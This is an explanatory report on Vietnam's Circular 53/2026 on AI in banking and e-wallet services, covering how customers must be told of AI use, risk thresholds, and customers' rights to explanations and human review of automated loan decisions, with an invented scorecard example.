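# Vietnam's rules on telling bank customers when AI is used

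## How the central bank came to regulate AI in banking

In February 2026 the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV), the central bank, published a draft rule requiring banks and e-wallet providers to tell customers before an AI system dealt with them. The draft also gave customers a way to contest decisions based on AI and imposed a long list of internal safety duties on the institutions. The SBV issued the final rule as Circular 53/2026/TT-NHNN, dated 30 September 2026. Vietnamese newspapers reported it on 8 October, and it has been in force since 15 November. The final text also caps the payments that AI may make on a customer's behalf. This account of Circular 53 relies on press reports, not the text itself.

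### The State Bank and its circulars

The SBV issues the currency and runs monetary policy, but it also licenses and supervises Vietnam's banks and payment companies. It ranks as a ministry, and its Governor is a member of the Government. That rank lets it issue circulars, which are binding rules that carry out a law in one field. A circular ranks below the laws that the National Assembly passes and the decrees that the Government issues, and it must be consistent with both. This ranking matters because the circular on AI in banking and the law above it set different deadlines.

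Staff at the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV) draft a circular, the SBV publishes the draft and collects comments, and the Governor signs the result without a National Assembly vote. The SBV's press release *Về việc ban hành Thông tư số 26/2026/TT-NHNN* (2026) reports that a circular on an unrelated subject drew on a review of the existing rules, the opinion of higher authorities, and comments from the agencies and organisations concerned. The SBV's Information Technology Department handled the drafting for AI, and its officials have also done most of the public explaining.

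### The AI Law

Circular 53 implements Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (*Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, No. 134/2025/QH15), or AI Law, which the National Assembly passed on 10 December 2025. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and applies to almost everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI in Vietnam, with an exception for defence, security and cryptography.

The law sorts AI systems into three risk classes. A high-risk system is one that could do significant harm to life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people or organisations, or national and public interests. A medium-risk system is one that may confuse, influence or manipulate users because they do not realise they are dealing with an AI or AI-generated material. All other systems are low-risk.

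The medium-risk class is unusual because it depends on what users may fail to notice, however small the stakes, so it bears directly on customer notice. A bank chatbot that a customer could mistake for a clerk appears to be medium-risk even if it only answers questions about branch opening hours.

Providers classify the risk of their own systems before putting them into use. If they classify a system as medium- or high-risk, they must keep a file supporting that classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the law's requirements) before use, and they undergo periodic inspection. If a high-risk system causes damage despite everyone following the rules, the organisation that deployed it must still compensate the victim, unless the victim caused the damage deliberately or the cause was force majeure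 or an emergency. Medium-risk systems receive lighter supervision, through reports, spot checks or an independent assessment, and their operators' main duty is transparency. The authorities check a low-risk system when there is an incident, a complaint or another safety reason.

Article 11 of the AI Law contains the general transparency duty. Providers must design and run any system that interacts directly with people so that users can recognise it as AI, unless another legal provision makes an exception. Deployers must also give clear notice when they publish AI-made text, sound or images that could mislead people about real events or persons. The article leaves the form of these notices to the Government and does not specify when a user must know. The SBV's draft, by contrast, called for notice in advance.

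The law's definition of "provider" includes anyone who puts an AI system into use under their own name or brand, regardless of who built it. On a plain reading, a bank that buys a chatbot and gives it the bank's name becomes the provider, so the bank itself has the duty to make the chatbot recognisable as AI.

The SBV's authority to add rules for banking comes from Article 6, under which the Government, ministries and ministry-level agencies set detailed requirements on safety, risk management and deployment conditions for AI in the fields they oversee. These requirements must be consistent with the law. The official title of Circular 53 repeats the same three subjects almost word for word. Article 6 names health care and education as fields that call for stricter control and does not name banking, although its list is open-ended. VIFC Insight, a website that covers Vietnamese financial regulation,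 describes the result as two tiers, in which the law sets a national minimum and the circular applies it to banks.

The law's test of "significant harm" is a vague one for a bank to apply to its own software. According to Báo Mới's *AI trong ngân hàng phải tuân thủ những quy định gì?* (2026), Article 4 of the circular uses amounts of money instead: a system is high-risk if it makes payments above certain thresholds by itself, or if it decides by itself on loans of 50 million dong (about $1,900) or more. A bank can apply this test without legal advice, but the amount of money is only a rough measure of harm. Being refused a loan of 40 million dong may matter more to a street trader than being refused 400 million does to a company.

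### From the draft to Circular 53

The first English-language reports of the draft appeared around Tết, the Lunar New Year holiday. Vietstock's *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking* (2026) was published on 20 February, and MLex's *Vietnam's central bank to establish rules on AI application in banking activities* (2026) followed five days later. According to VietnamPlus, the SBV expected the rules to take effect from March, when the AI Law also came into force. That would have left a few weeks at most for comment, revision and signature.

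The SBV did not issue the circular by the March date. By April the law firm Baker McKenzie was telling clients only to expect it sometime in 2026. The AI Law was already in force by then, so for eight and a half months banks worked under the general statute without the banking rules that were supposed to explain how to apply it.

SBV officials continued to discuss AI in public. In June, Hoang Minh Tien, deputy head of the bank's Information Technology Department, said that more than 70 per cent of Vietnam's credit institutions had adopted AI or machine learning (Vietstock, *Banks accelerate AI adoption*, 2026). On 13 July, the Governor, Phạm Đức Ấn, told the banking sector's information technology conference that the use of AI must go together with risk governance. He added that the sector would not give up system safety, data safety or customers' trust for short-term speed (State Bank of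 Vietnam, 2026).

At a seminar in Hanoi on 5 August, officials said that the SBV would classify banking AI by risk, according to Vietstock's *Central bank enhances oversight of AI in banking operations* (2026). Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026) reported that the proposal had three levels, as in the AI Law. The next day, Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026) reported that Tien had described limits on the transactions that AI could approve alone, with human oversight for larger transactions and for loan approvals.

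These limits seem to have been a late addition. Baker McKenzie's summary of the earlier draft covers safety, risk classification, deployment conditions, customer rights and incident reporting, but mentions no cap on payments. The February press reports focus on chatbots, hotlines and complaints. Between spring and August, the SBV widened its focus from AI that talks to customers to include AI that moves their money. Most coverage of the final circular has been about the latter.

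Tien's department expected to submit the draft to the Governor by the third quarter of the year, according to Viet Nam News' *Banking sector takes measures to ensure safety in AI era*. The SBV met that target on 30 September, the last day of the quarter. Institutions then had a little over six weeks before the circular took effect.

### Which institutions it covers

The February draft applied to six kinds of institution, according to Baker McKenzie. Two are credit institutions, which include finance companies as well as ordinary banks, and the Vietnamese branches of foreign banks. Payment intermediaries are licensed non-bank companies that handle payments, such as e-wallet providers. Credit information companies collect borrowers' repayment records and sell reports or scores to lenders. The last two are state bodies. The Vietnam Asset Management Company takes bad loans off banks' books, and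 the Deposit Insurance of Vietnam pays depositors when a bank fails.

The final scope, as listed by Báo Mới, includes the first four groups and adds providers of Mobile Money, a service that lets people pay from an account with their phone operator instead of a bank. The list omits the asset management company and the deposit insurer, but they may still be covered because it ends with a catch-all for other units within the circular's scope. Only the official text could show whether that includes them.

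Another SBV rule is a likely explanation for the change. Circular 77/2025, on the security of online banking, has applied since 1 March 2026. It covers credit institutions, foreign bank branches, payment intermediaries, Mobile Money providers and credit information companies, according to a press release from the State Bank of Vietnam (2026). The reports of Circular 53 name the same five groups, so the SBV appears to have replaced a list drawn up for AI with the one it already used for digital services. Customers mostly gain from this. Few people ever deal with the bad-debt company or the deposit insurer, whereas Mobile Money is largely for people without a bank account, who may have little experience of automated financial services.

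Telling customers about AI is a small part of what these institutions have to do. According to Baker McKenzie, the draft required an institution to complete a risk-classification file and security tests before switching a system on, and an impact assessment if the system was high-risk. The institution also had to set measurable criteria for readiness, such as the model's accuracy. Once the system was running, it had to keep logs, watch for model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data) and review its staff's competence every year. It remained fully responsible for AI it bought from outside. It had to report a serious incident to the SBV within 24 hours, and again within five working days of the repair.

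Reports of the final text describe a similar structure. VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026) mentions continuous monitoring of high-risk systems, supervisors with the authority and skill to override or suspend the AI's decisions, and an emergency switch that stops or isolates the system. After a serious incident, the institution must use the switch and, where necessary, return to manual operation.

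### The SBV's reasons, and the reaction

In February the SBV presented the rules largely as customer protection. According to VietnamPlus, it wanted to control the risks of AI's rapid spread through banking, ensure fair treatment and protect vulnerable groups. The use of generative AI chatbots to answer customers' questions about transactions, cards and interest rates had raised concerns about data security, accuracy and privacy.

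The October explanation was more technical. Thanh Xuân (2026) reported in *AI tự động thanh toán trên 10 triệu đồng/giao dịch* that the circular was meant to put the AI Law into concrete terms and give the sector a single framework, with requirements in proportion to each system's risk. The explanation listed dangers involving cybersecurity, data safety, faulty models, and dependence on third parties and supply chains. It mentioned customers last, as people whose rights and interests these problems could affect. Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026) adds model bias to the SBV's concerns.

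Both explanations describe general kinds of risk. As the press reported them, neither mentions an incident in which a Vietnamese bank's AI misled or harmed a customer. A supervisor need not wait for a scandal before making rules, but the SBV's statements provide no baseline of past harm for measuring whether the circular has helped.

The SBV is responsible for expanding AI in banking as well as deciding how strictly to regulate it. According to the State Bank of Vietnam, a national strategy assigns it to lead a task called "AI for banking" for 2026–2030, which is expected to produce AI models, products and services for banks. The strategy also encourages automated credit scoring and virtual assistants.

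Lê Hoàng Chính Quang, who heads the Information Technology Department, explained how the two roles fit together in an interview with Hồng Dung (2026) in *Ứng dụng AI*. Vietnamese banks process about 100 million payments a day, worth roughly 1.2 quadrillion dong (about $46 billion), and he argued that at this volume AI is becoming an important tool for spotting anomalies and supporting quick decisions. He expects it to cut costs, catch fraud, and help small firms and people with no credit history get loans, because lenders could judge them on more kinds of data. His condition is that banks remain responsible to their customers even when they buy the technology from others. The circular makes this a rule, and Tuoi Tre News reports that an institution may not escape liability by citing an AI system's autonomy or results supplied by a third party, except where a law allows it.

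Little public comment has come from outside the SBV, and most of it explains the rules without judging them. Baker McKenzie's note is a summary for clients. AusCham Vietnam, the Australian chamber of commerce in the country, circulated materials on the draft, and VIFC Insight drew on them for its own article. Neither the note nor the article makes a case against the draft.

The most informative reaction came from an unnamed executive at a state-owned bank, who spoke to VnExpress in October. The executive said that at most banks people still take part in payment transactions and AI does not yet make payments alone. At the executive's own bank, people also still check loan approvals. The executive thought AI might play a larger part in customers' transactions in the near future, once banks were ready and the rules were more open. This is only one person's view of the industry, but if it is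 right, the payment rules govern something that hardly exists yet, and most customers would first notice the rules on chatbots and automated hotlines.

### When existing systems must comply

A system that a bank launches now must meet the circular from its first day. Tuoi Tre News reports that AI systems in official operation before 15 November 2026 must meet all the new requirements by 1 March 2027. Under the AI Law, the deadline for systems that were already running is later, 1 September 2027.

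Both dates can be correct because they apply to different sets of duties, so each system has two deadlines. Article 35 of the AI Law gives systems in health care, education and finance 18 months from 1 March 2026, until 1 September 2027, to comply with "this Law". It covers only systems that were in operation before the law took effect. The other date, in March, is the deadline for meeting the circular's requirements, and it applies to systems that were in operation before the circular took effect.

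| When the system went into operation | Must meet the AI Law | Must meet Circular 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026 | by 1 September 2027 | by 1 March 2027 |
| 1 March to 14 November 2026 | from its first day | by 1 March 2027 |
| 15 November 2026 or later | from its first day | from its first day |

The problem is in the top row. Some of the circular's duties have no counterpart in the law, such as the agreement a customer must sign before AI may make payments, so the SBV was free to choose its own date for them. Other duties overlap with the law, which already requires that people be able to recognise an AI system when they deal with one and gives older bank chatbots until September 2027 to comply. If the circular requires much the same thing by March, it removes six months that the National Assembly granted. Article 35 also allows older systems to keep operating during the grace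 period unless the authorities find a danger of serious harm. A bank could therefore argue that a circular, which ranks below a law, cannot shorten the period. No bank appears to have made this argument publicly, and it would be awkward for a bank to make it to its own supervisor.

The earlier date also departs from the SBV's first plan. According to VietnamPlus, the February draft gave existing systems until September 2027, in line with the law. With a start in March 2026, banks would have had about a year and a half to adapt. They now have three and a half months from the circular's entry into force, or five months from the day the Governor signed it.

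The March date comes from a single newspaper report and may be wrong. 1 March 2027 is also the AI Law's deadline for older systems outside health care, education and finance, so the reporter could have taken the date from the wrong text. The headline is another reason for doubt, because it gives the high-risk threshold as $3,800, the daily figure for companies, while the article gives $380 per payment for individuals. But the sentence about the deadline ties it to 15 November 2026, a date that is not in the AI Law and can only have come from the circular. More likely, the SBV chose to apply the law's general deadline to banks instead of the longer one for finance. In either case, a bank that has its older systems ready by 1 March 2027 meets the deadlines in both the law and the circular.

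## What customers must be told, and when

Circular 53 requires banks and e-wallet providers to tell customers from the start when an AI system is dealing with them directly. Lecourrier.vn's *L'adoption de l'IA dans le secteur bancaire nécessite une surveillance stricte* (2026) gives the fullest account of this duty; the site belongs to a French-language Vietnamese newspaper. Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026) confirms more briefly that banks must notify customers when they interact with AI. The rule could affect most adults in Vietnam, since nearly 89 per cent of people aged 15 and over had a payment account at the end of 2025, according to Lecourrier.vn.

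The February draft contained much the same duty, but VietnamPlus reported that notice was due before an institution deployed AI tools with customers. The draft also required notice when AI detected customers' emotions or sorted them by bodily features, and disclosure of AI-made images, sound and video. Lecourrier.vn's account of the final text mentions neither of these additional duties.

### Who must tell whom, and about which tools

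VietnamPlus gave three examples of tools the draft covered: chatbots, which answer typed questions; automated hotlines, which answer spoken ones; and virtual assistants, a looser term for software that may also carry out tasks in a bank's app. The draft could therefore cover other tools too. For Circular 53, Lecourrier.vn lists no tools and gives only the general condition that the AI interacts directly with customers.

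| | February draft | Circular 53 | AI Law, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Banks and payment intermediaries | Institutions under the circular | The system's provider |
| Who must know | Customers | Customers | Anyone using the system |
| When | Before the institution deploys the tool | From the start | While using the system |
| Which AI | Virtual assistants, hotlines, chatbots and similar tools | AI that interacts directly with customers | AI that interacts directly with people |
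| Form | Clear disclosure | No form reported | The Government decides |

A general condition adapts better to new products than a list does, but it leaves some borderline cases. One is a marketing email that AI writes and sends and that needs no reply. According to VietnamPlus, the draft concerned AI in "customer communications", which could include such an email, whereas "interacts" suggests an exchange. Another is eKYC, the remote identity check in which software compares the customer's face on a phone camera with an identity document. The customer is dealing with a machine, but all three of the draft's examples are tools that communicate in words.

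The word "customers" also excludes some people who deal with a bank's AI, such as someone who asks a chatbot how to open an account, or a borrower's brother who answers an automated call about an overdue loan. The AI Law covers them because its definition of a user includes anyone who interacts directly with the system.

Baker McKenzie wrote in April that the draft required "clear disclosure" that the customer was engaging with AI. None of the accounts specifies wording, a symbol or a type size. A bank might reasonably use a line of text in a chat and a spoken sentence on a hotline, but these would be its own choices.

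### Before deployment or from the start

Read literally, a requirement to notify customers "before deploying" a chatbot could be met with a single announcement. A bank could email its customers in March to say that a chatbot would begin answering questions in April, and someone who opened the chat a year later might see nothing. With notice from the start of an interaction, the customer learns about the AI each time, when the information is useful. If the draft required a single announcement and the circular requires notice in each conversation, the SBV changed the substance of the rule.

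A change of wording is more likely. VietnamPlus writes in its opening sentence that institutions notify customers in advance "when AI systems are used to interact directly with them", which describes a conversation better than a product launch. Baker McKenzie's phrase about a customer who "is engaging with AI" also fits a notice in the conversation. Translation may explain the rest, since VietnamPlus was writing in English and Lecourrier.vn in French about rules drafted in Vietnamese. Vietstock also uses the phrase "before deploying", but it republished the same news report, so it is not independent support for that wording.

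On this reading, the two versions differ by a few seconds, and under both the caller learns that AI is being used before asking a question. A hotline that gave notice before using AI would play a recorded message and then connect the voice bot, while one that gave notice from the start could let the bot introduce itself as AI in its first sentence.

The final wording makes it risky for a bank to disclose its use of AI only in a one-off email or in the terms a customer accepts when opening an account. Neither reaches the customer at the start of an interaction, so the bank would have to argue that a customer who learned about the AI long ago still counts as informed.

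Báo Mới reports that a bank and its customer must reach an agreement before AI may make payments automatically, so customers should know about the AI before it makes any payment from their account.

Customers who are told that a chatbot is AI may still have to use it if the bank offers no alternative. Neither Lecourrier.vn's account of the circular nor Baker McKenzie's summary of the draft mentions a right to refuse the chatbot and speak to a person from the start. Customers who hear the notice can, however, double-check an answer or withhold some personal details.

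### Emotion recognition and biometric classification

Emotion recognition software estimates a person's mood from signals such as tone of voice, choice of words or facial expression. A call centre might use it to send angry callers to senior staff. Biometric classification uses a person's face, voice or another bodily trait to sort them into a group, such as an age group or sex.

Classification differs from biometric verification, which checks whether the person on camera is the account holder. Many Vietnamese customers have probably used verification already, because existing rules require the account holder's biometrics for online transactions above 10 million dong (about $380), according to VnExpress. Customers know when they are holding up a phone for a face check, but callers have no similar sign that a program is rating their voices for anger, which is a good reason to require a separate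 notice.

According to VietnamPlus, the draft required institutions to notify users if they used AI for either purpose. That wording would have covered a phone call between a customer and a human employee if AI software monitored the call, because the duty did not depend on AI conducting the conversation.

It is unclear whether this duty survived. Lecourrier.vn describes the circular's other duties to customers in some detail but leaves this one out, and Baker McKenzie's April summary of the draft doesn't mention it either. The SBV may have dropped the clause by April, or both writers may have omitted it for brevity. A law firm would have some reason to tell its clients about an extra notice, but Baker McKenzie covered customer rights in two short paragraphs, so its omission is only weak evidence that the clause was dropped.

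If the SBV did drop the clause, the AI Law does not replace it, because the law has no specific requirement to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric classification. Article 7 prohibits using data for AI in ways that break other laws, including the rules on personal data. A customer might therefore learn about the software when the bank explains how it uses her data, but this could happen long before the call.

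The missing clause would matter most in sales. The draft also prohibited banks from using AI to exploit a customer's age, disability or financial hardship to market risky or unsuitable products. Software that detects distress in a caller's voice could make such selling easier, and without a notice the caller would be unlikely to find out about it. The AI Law also bans exploiting vulnerable people, and names children, the elderly, disabled people and ethnic minorities among others, but it does not name people in financial difficulty.

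### Labels on AI-made images, sound and video

VietnamPlus reported that the draft required clear disclosure of any AI-generated content, including images, audio and video, to prevent misunderstanding. Lecourrier.vn's report on the final text does not mention this duty either, but whether it was kept matters less because the AI Law has labelling rules that apply to banks anyway.

Article 11 of the law, as passed by the National Assembly, requires the provider of an AI system to put a machine-readable mark on the sound, images and video the system produces. Software can detect this mark, but a viewer may not see it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work, must put an easily recognisable label on sound, images or video that imitate a real person's face or voice or recreate a real event. Other AI-made material, including text, needs a clear notice if it could give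 a false impression of real people or events.

The draft circular may have required more disclosure than the law does. If "any content" meant what it appears to mean, a bank that advertised a savings account with an AI-made picture of a smiling family would have had to disclose that AI made the picture. Under the law, the picture needs only the machine-readable mark, unless viewers might take the family for real customers. Whatever the circular contains, the law requires a visible label on a video in which an AI copy of the bank's chairman announces a new interest rate, and a recognisable label on a hotline that speaks in the cloned voice of a real employee. If the SBV removed its own clause, customers would mainly lose disclosure of harmless illustrations and would keep it for the imitations most likely to deceive them.

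### From a card fee to a loan

Suppose a customer asks about an unfamiliar card fee in her bank's app and an AI assistant replies. Because the assistant is dealing with her directly, the bank must tell her that it is using AI under both the draft and Circular 53. The only real doubt is what form that notice must take. If the assistant introduces itself as a "virtual assistant", the bank can argue that it has given notice, but the phrase does not mention AI and some customers may not realize that is what it means.

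The assistant cannot explain the fee and passes her to a human agent. While the agent types, a program reads the conversation and suggests replies. The AI is now interacting with the agent rather than the customer, so under the reported wording the bank does not have to notify her again. The AI Law supports the same conclusion, because the agent interacts with the system and uses its output.

This becomes less convincing as the agent does less. An agent who reads the AI's suggestions but writes her own answers is clearly the person talking to the customer, while one who approves AI-written replies with a click, in ten chats at once, is closer to a chatbot's supervisor. The press accounts give no test for distinguishing the two, and a bank could try to avoid the notice by keeping a person in the chat in name only. They also mention no duty to tell the customer when the AI has handed over to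 a person. If the program also rated the customer's mood, the draft would have required a notice about the rating even though a person was replying.

She then applies in the same app for a loan of 60 million dong (about $2,300), and an AI model scores her application using data such as her income and repayment history. The model does not converse with her, so the duty to give notice from the start does not clearly apply. If the assistant collects her details, the bank must disclose that the assistant is AI. But that disclosure does not tell her that another AI system will help decide whether she gets the loan.

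For decisions like this one, the circular relies on customers asking for an explanation. Lecourrier.vn reports that institutions must keep the reasons and key factors behind automated decisions that affect customers' legal liability, financial obligations or access to services, and explain them on request. But a customer who doesn't know that a model scored her has little reason to ask. The most serious weakness in the notice duty, as reported, is that the bank must disclose AI when she asks about a card fee but apparently not when it assesses her for a loan, which matters much more to her.

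She may be entitled to some general information, depending on the amount of the loan and on who makes the decision:

- **AI decides on the 60 million dong by itself.** The loan is above the circular's threshold of 50 million dong, so the system is high-risk. Article 14 of the AI Law requires the deployer of a high-risk system to give users and "affected persons" public information about what it does, how it works and what its risks are. A loan applicant is an affected person, because the definition includes people whose access to a service depends on the system. A page on the bank's website might satisfy this duty, and she might never see it. The Prime Minister also draws up a list of high-risk systems under the law, and it is unclear whether every system above the circular's threshold will be on it.
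- **AI decides on a smaller loan by itself.** At 40 million dong, the amount alone would not make the system high-risk, so she might not get even the general information.
- **A loan officer decides with the score on screen.** The bank could argue that a person made the decision and that it was not automated at all.

The last arrangement may be the most common, since people still check loan approvals at the state-owned bank whose executive spoke to VnExpress. These checks may protect applicants from a bad score, but could also leave them unaware that they were scored.

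### What the banking rule adds to the AI Law

The AI Law requires that users be able to recognise the system as AI. A robot icon and an obviously synthetic voice might be enough, without any explanation. Under Circular 53, however, the institution must tell customers at the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI.

A bank has to satisfy both rules, and each makes the other harder to evade. A sentence in pale grey type below the chat window might count as telling the customer, but it would help few people recognise the AI. The law also requires providers and deployers to maintain the information for as long as they supply the system. A notice that appears once and then scrolls out of sight may therefore not be enough for a long conversation.

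The circular also makes it clearer who is responsible, because it places the duty on the financial institution. Under the law, a bank counts as the provider of a chatbot that carries its name. If the assistant on a bank's website carries a software company's brand, the duty to make it recognisable falls on that company. The bank is then a deployer, and most of Article 11's specific duties for deployers concern published content, not conversations. Article 15 does require deployers of medium-risk systems to ensure transparency, but it refers back to Article 11 for the details.

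A clear notice may reduce a bank's paperwork. The medium-risk class depends on users not realising that they are dealing with AI, so a bank could argue that a chatbot identified as AI in its first line is low-risk and needs no classification file. The Government sets the detailed criteria and may not accept this argument, but if it does, banks would have their own reason to make the notice prominent.

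The circular adds little for a bank that already tells customers its chatbot is AI. It matters more on the phone, where callers see no icon and can mistake a good synthetic voice for a person.

### Penalties and inspection

Neither Lecourrier.vn nor VnExpress reports a penalty in Circular 53 for failing to give notice, and VietnamPlus and Baker McKenzie reported none in the draft. Article 29 of the AI Law provides general sanctions for breaches of that law and of other legislation on AI, which should include the circular. Offenders may face an administrative penalty or criminal prosecution, depending on the nature, seriousness and consequences of the breach.

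The article gives no penalty amounts and leaves the details of administrative penalties to the Government. It describes the violations as ones that AI systems cause, which fits a wrongful loan refusal better than a failure to disclose AI use at the start of a chat.

Article 7 offers a firmer basis for punishing deliberate deception. It prohibits concealing information that must be disclosed, and removing or falsifying compulsory labels and warnings. A bank that gave its chatbot a human name and programmed it to deny being software would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether forgetting the notice would also break it, because concealment suggests intent.

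Customers can claim compensation under civil law if a breach causes them damage, but a customer rarely loses money just because a notice is missing. If a chatbot quotes the wrong card fee, for example, the wrong figure causes the loss, and the customer can complain about that whether or not the bank disclosed that it was using AI.

Inspectors could check chatbots fairly easily, since the notice should appear near the top of each saved conversation. The AI Law requires organisations under inspection to hand over their logs, and the authorities must publish inspection findings and penalty decisions as the legislation provides. The circular sets out what banks must tell customers, but it would take inspections or test calls to find out whether they do so, and experiments to find out whether the notice changes customers' behaviour. A test call that found no notice in December 2026 would not prove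 a breach, because a hotline already running when the circular took effect may still be within its grace period.

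## What customers can demand after an AI decision

Under Circular 53, a customer who loses out through an automated decision can ask the bank to explain it and, if she complains, to have a person review it. Dân trí lists both among the circular's main requirements. She has to know or suspect that AI made the decision before she can ask for either, and the bank's duty to notify customers does not guarantee that she will.

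### The right to an explanation

The duty to explain depends on what an automated decision affects. A refused loan or a blocked payment affects the customer's access to services, and a higher interest rate affects her financial obligations. Lecourrier.vn also lists legal liability, which might be affected when a system decides whether the customer or the bank bears the loss from a disputed card payment. A chatbot's wrong answer about a fee probably falls outside the duty, because it isn't a decision.

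The draft used looser wording, requiring an explanation of decisions that "affect customer rights", according to Baker McKenzie's summary. A bank could have replied that nobody has a right to a loan. The phrase "access to services" makes that reply much harder.

No report of the circular mentions a minimum amount for the bank's duty to give reasons. The 50 million dong threshold that makes a lending system high-risk does not seem to limit this duty, so a customer refused a loan of 5 million dong could ask for reasons too. The reports also don't mention a deadline for the bank's answer or how long it must keep its records.

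A bank can explain an old decision only if it saved the right things at the time. Nguyễn (2026), in *AI trong ngân hàng*, sets out what a consultant at the accounting and advisory firm KPMG thinks those things are:

- the data, with their source, date and quality checks
- the version of the model, its settings and whether the bank had approved it for use
- the score, the cut-off, the main factors and any business rules that applied
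- who reviewed or overrode the result, when and why
- any complaint or error that came to light afterwards

A single reference number should link all the records of a decision. Nguyễn adds that banks commonly save only the final result, and that even complete documentation of a model doesn't help once the applicant's original data are gone. Debts, balances and credit records change from month to month, so a bank that reruns the model in June may not learn why it refused someone in March.

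She also warns against two poor substitutes for an explanation. One is the model's general accuracy, since a model can predict defaults well across 100,000 borrowers and still have relied on a wrong record in one file. The other is a plausible reason that nobody has checked against the data. For example, "insufficient income" misleads an applicant whose low score came from a late payment.

### A refused applicant asks why

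Suppose the AI decides by itself to refuse the customer who applied for a loan of 60 million dong in her bank's app, and she asks for the reasons. The bank uses a scorecard, a simple credit model that adds or subtracts points for each fact about the applicant. It lends at 600 or above, and a typical approved applicant scores 640. The customer scores 572. The table shows how these invented figures add up.

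| Her situation | Typical approved applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayments would take 45% of her income | 30% | −30 |
| 35 days late on another loan last year | No late payments | −32 |
| Five months in her job | Three years | −16 |
| Three other loan applications this month | None | −10 |
| Eight years as the bank's customer | Three years | +20 |
| **Total** | | **−68** |

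The bank might reply that the main factors were a late payment, high repayments relative to income and a short time in her job. This answer would be true and would probably satisfy the duty as the press describes it, but it would leave out much of what she needs to contest the refusal.

She cannot tell from the letter that she missed the cut-off by 28 points and that the late payment took 32 points off her score. She would have passed without that record, but because she doesn't know this, she might spend her effort on proving that her job is secure. The letter also doesn't name the lender that reported the late payment or give the date, and she needs those details to notice if the record belongs to someone else or if she paid on time. Nor does it state the income the model used, so she couldn't tell if the model counted her salary of 16 million dong a month but left out the 4 million she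 earns from an online shop.

The list also depends on whom the bank compares her with. An applicant who only just passes might have repayments at 42 per cent of income. Compared with that applicant, she loses 6 points for her repayments instead of 30, so they would drop off a list of three main factors. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would include the cut-off, even though the bank may have raised it from 570 the week before to slow its lending.

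### When the model is too complex to explain

Banks can object that this example is too easy, because a scorecard's points already explain the decision. Other credit models combine hundreds of small decision trees or use a neural network. These models have no fixed number of points for each fact, because the effect of one fact depends on the others.

Suppose that in such a model a short time in a job lowers the score by 10 points, a late payment lowers it by 20, and the two together lower it by 50. The extra 20 points come from the combination. A common way to divide the total between the two facts is to use Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. The short job takes off 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its share is 20. The late payment takes off 20 or 40, so its share is 30. The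 shares add up to 50, and the bank can rank them as it would rank the rows of a scorecard.

This gives the bank a list, but the applicant could easily misread it. The late payment's share is 30 points, yet if she got the record removed she would gain 40, because the short job would then take off only 10. The shares are a reasonable way to divide up a total, but they don't show what would happen if one fact changed.

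The bank can test whether the late payment mattered by removing it from her saved application and running the same version of the model again. If the model then approves the loan, she has learned something she can act on. This works however complex the model is, because the bank only compares two results. But several changes might each have led to an approval, and the bank chooses which to mention. "You would have passed with a smaller loan" and "you would have passed without the late payment" may both be true, but only the second would prompt her to look for an error.

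A bank could also use a simpler model for lending, though that model might predict defaults less well and refuse some good borrowers. But the circular reportedly requires reasons and key factors, not an account of every calculation, so a bank can comply without giving up its complex model. The objection shows that explanations will be approximate, not that they are impossible. If a bank can't say even roughly why it refused someone, it has a problem with its own risk control as well as with the customer.

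Fraud detection is a harder case. If a bank explains that it blocked a payment because of a new phone and a recipient whose account was three days old, honest customers and thieves both learn how to get the payment through. None of the reports mentions an exception for fraud. A bank would probably give the general reason and withhold the exact triggers, and the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV) may have to decide whether that counts as explaining the "key factors".

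### Who reviews the decision, and how they could change it

Banks must arrange a human review when a customer complains about an automated decision, Tuoi Tre News reports. If a customer accepts a refusal without complaining, no person has to review it. Tuoi Tre News also described an August plan for people to oversee loan approvals, but reports of the final circular do not mention it. If the SBV dropped that plan, banks will rely more on customer complaints to find mistakes in loan decisions.

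The draft may have let more customers contest decisions than the final text does. In February, Vietnamnet carried a state news agency report that customers could contest decisions "made on the basis of AI systems", which covers a loan officer's refusal based on an AI score. Reports of the final text use the phrase "automated decisions", which may not cover that refusal. If the narrower wording is right, a bank could keep most refused applicants out of the review process by having an employee confirm each refusal with a click. The difference could also come from how the text was summarized and translated, and a cautious bank would review both kinds of decision.

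Little is known about who the reviewer must be. The draft called for "human personnel", and no report of the final text says that the reviewer must be senior, trained in credit or independent of the team that runs the model. VnExpress mentions powers to change the AI's decisions only for staff who supervise AI in operation. The sensible reading is that complaint reviewers need the same powers, because a call-centre employee who can only repeat the score can't review the decision, but the circular may treat complaints separately.

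In the refused applicant's case, the reviewer can use those powers to correct a fact without overriding the model. The applicant sends in a receipt proving that she paid the other loan on time. The reviewer removes the late payment, her score rises from 572 to 604, and the bank can approve the loan under its ordinary rules.

Suppose instead that the late payment was real, but she can show bank statements for the income from her shop. Her income is now 20 million dong and the repayments take 36 per cent of it, so she loses 12 points on that row of the table instead of 30. Her score is 590, which is still too low for approval. The reviewer can approve the loan only by overriding the model, perhaps because eight years of steady deposits are better evidence about her than five months in a job. This takes judgment and some courage, since the reviewer may have to answer for the loan if she defaults.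 Experiments on human reviewers give some evidence of how often people use this freedom.

A reviewer who does neither of these things and only runs the same data through the same model again will get 572 again, although on paper a person has reviewed the case. According to Lecourrier.vn, banks must document every human intervention in an AI decision, which would give the SBV a way to detect such reviews. If a bank received 2,000 complaints in a year and its reviewers changed no results, an inspector would have good reason to read some of the files.

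Even a successful review affects only that bank's decision. The bank can disregard a late payment recorded in error, but the error stays in the records of the company that supplied it. Unless the applicant gets it corrected there, the next lender will see it too.

### Whether the review is the last word

Tuoi Tre News reports that the outcome of the human review is "the final basis for resolving each complaint". This probably means that the bank must follow the reviewer's conclusion and cannot fall back on the AI's original decision, rather than that the customer has no further appeal. On that reading, if the reviewer decides that an applicant should have her loan, the lending department cannot refuse it because the AI rejected her.

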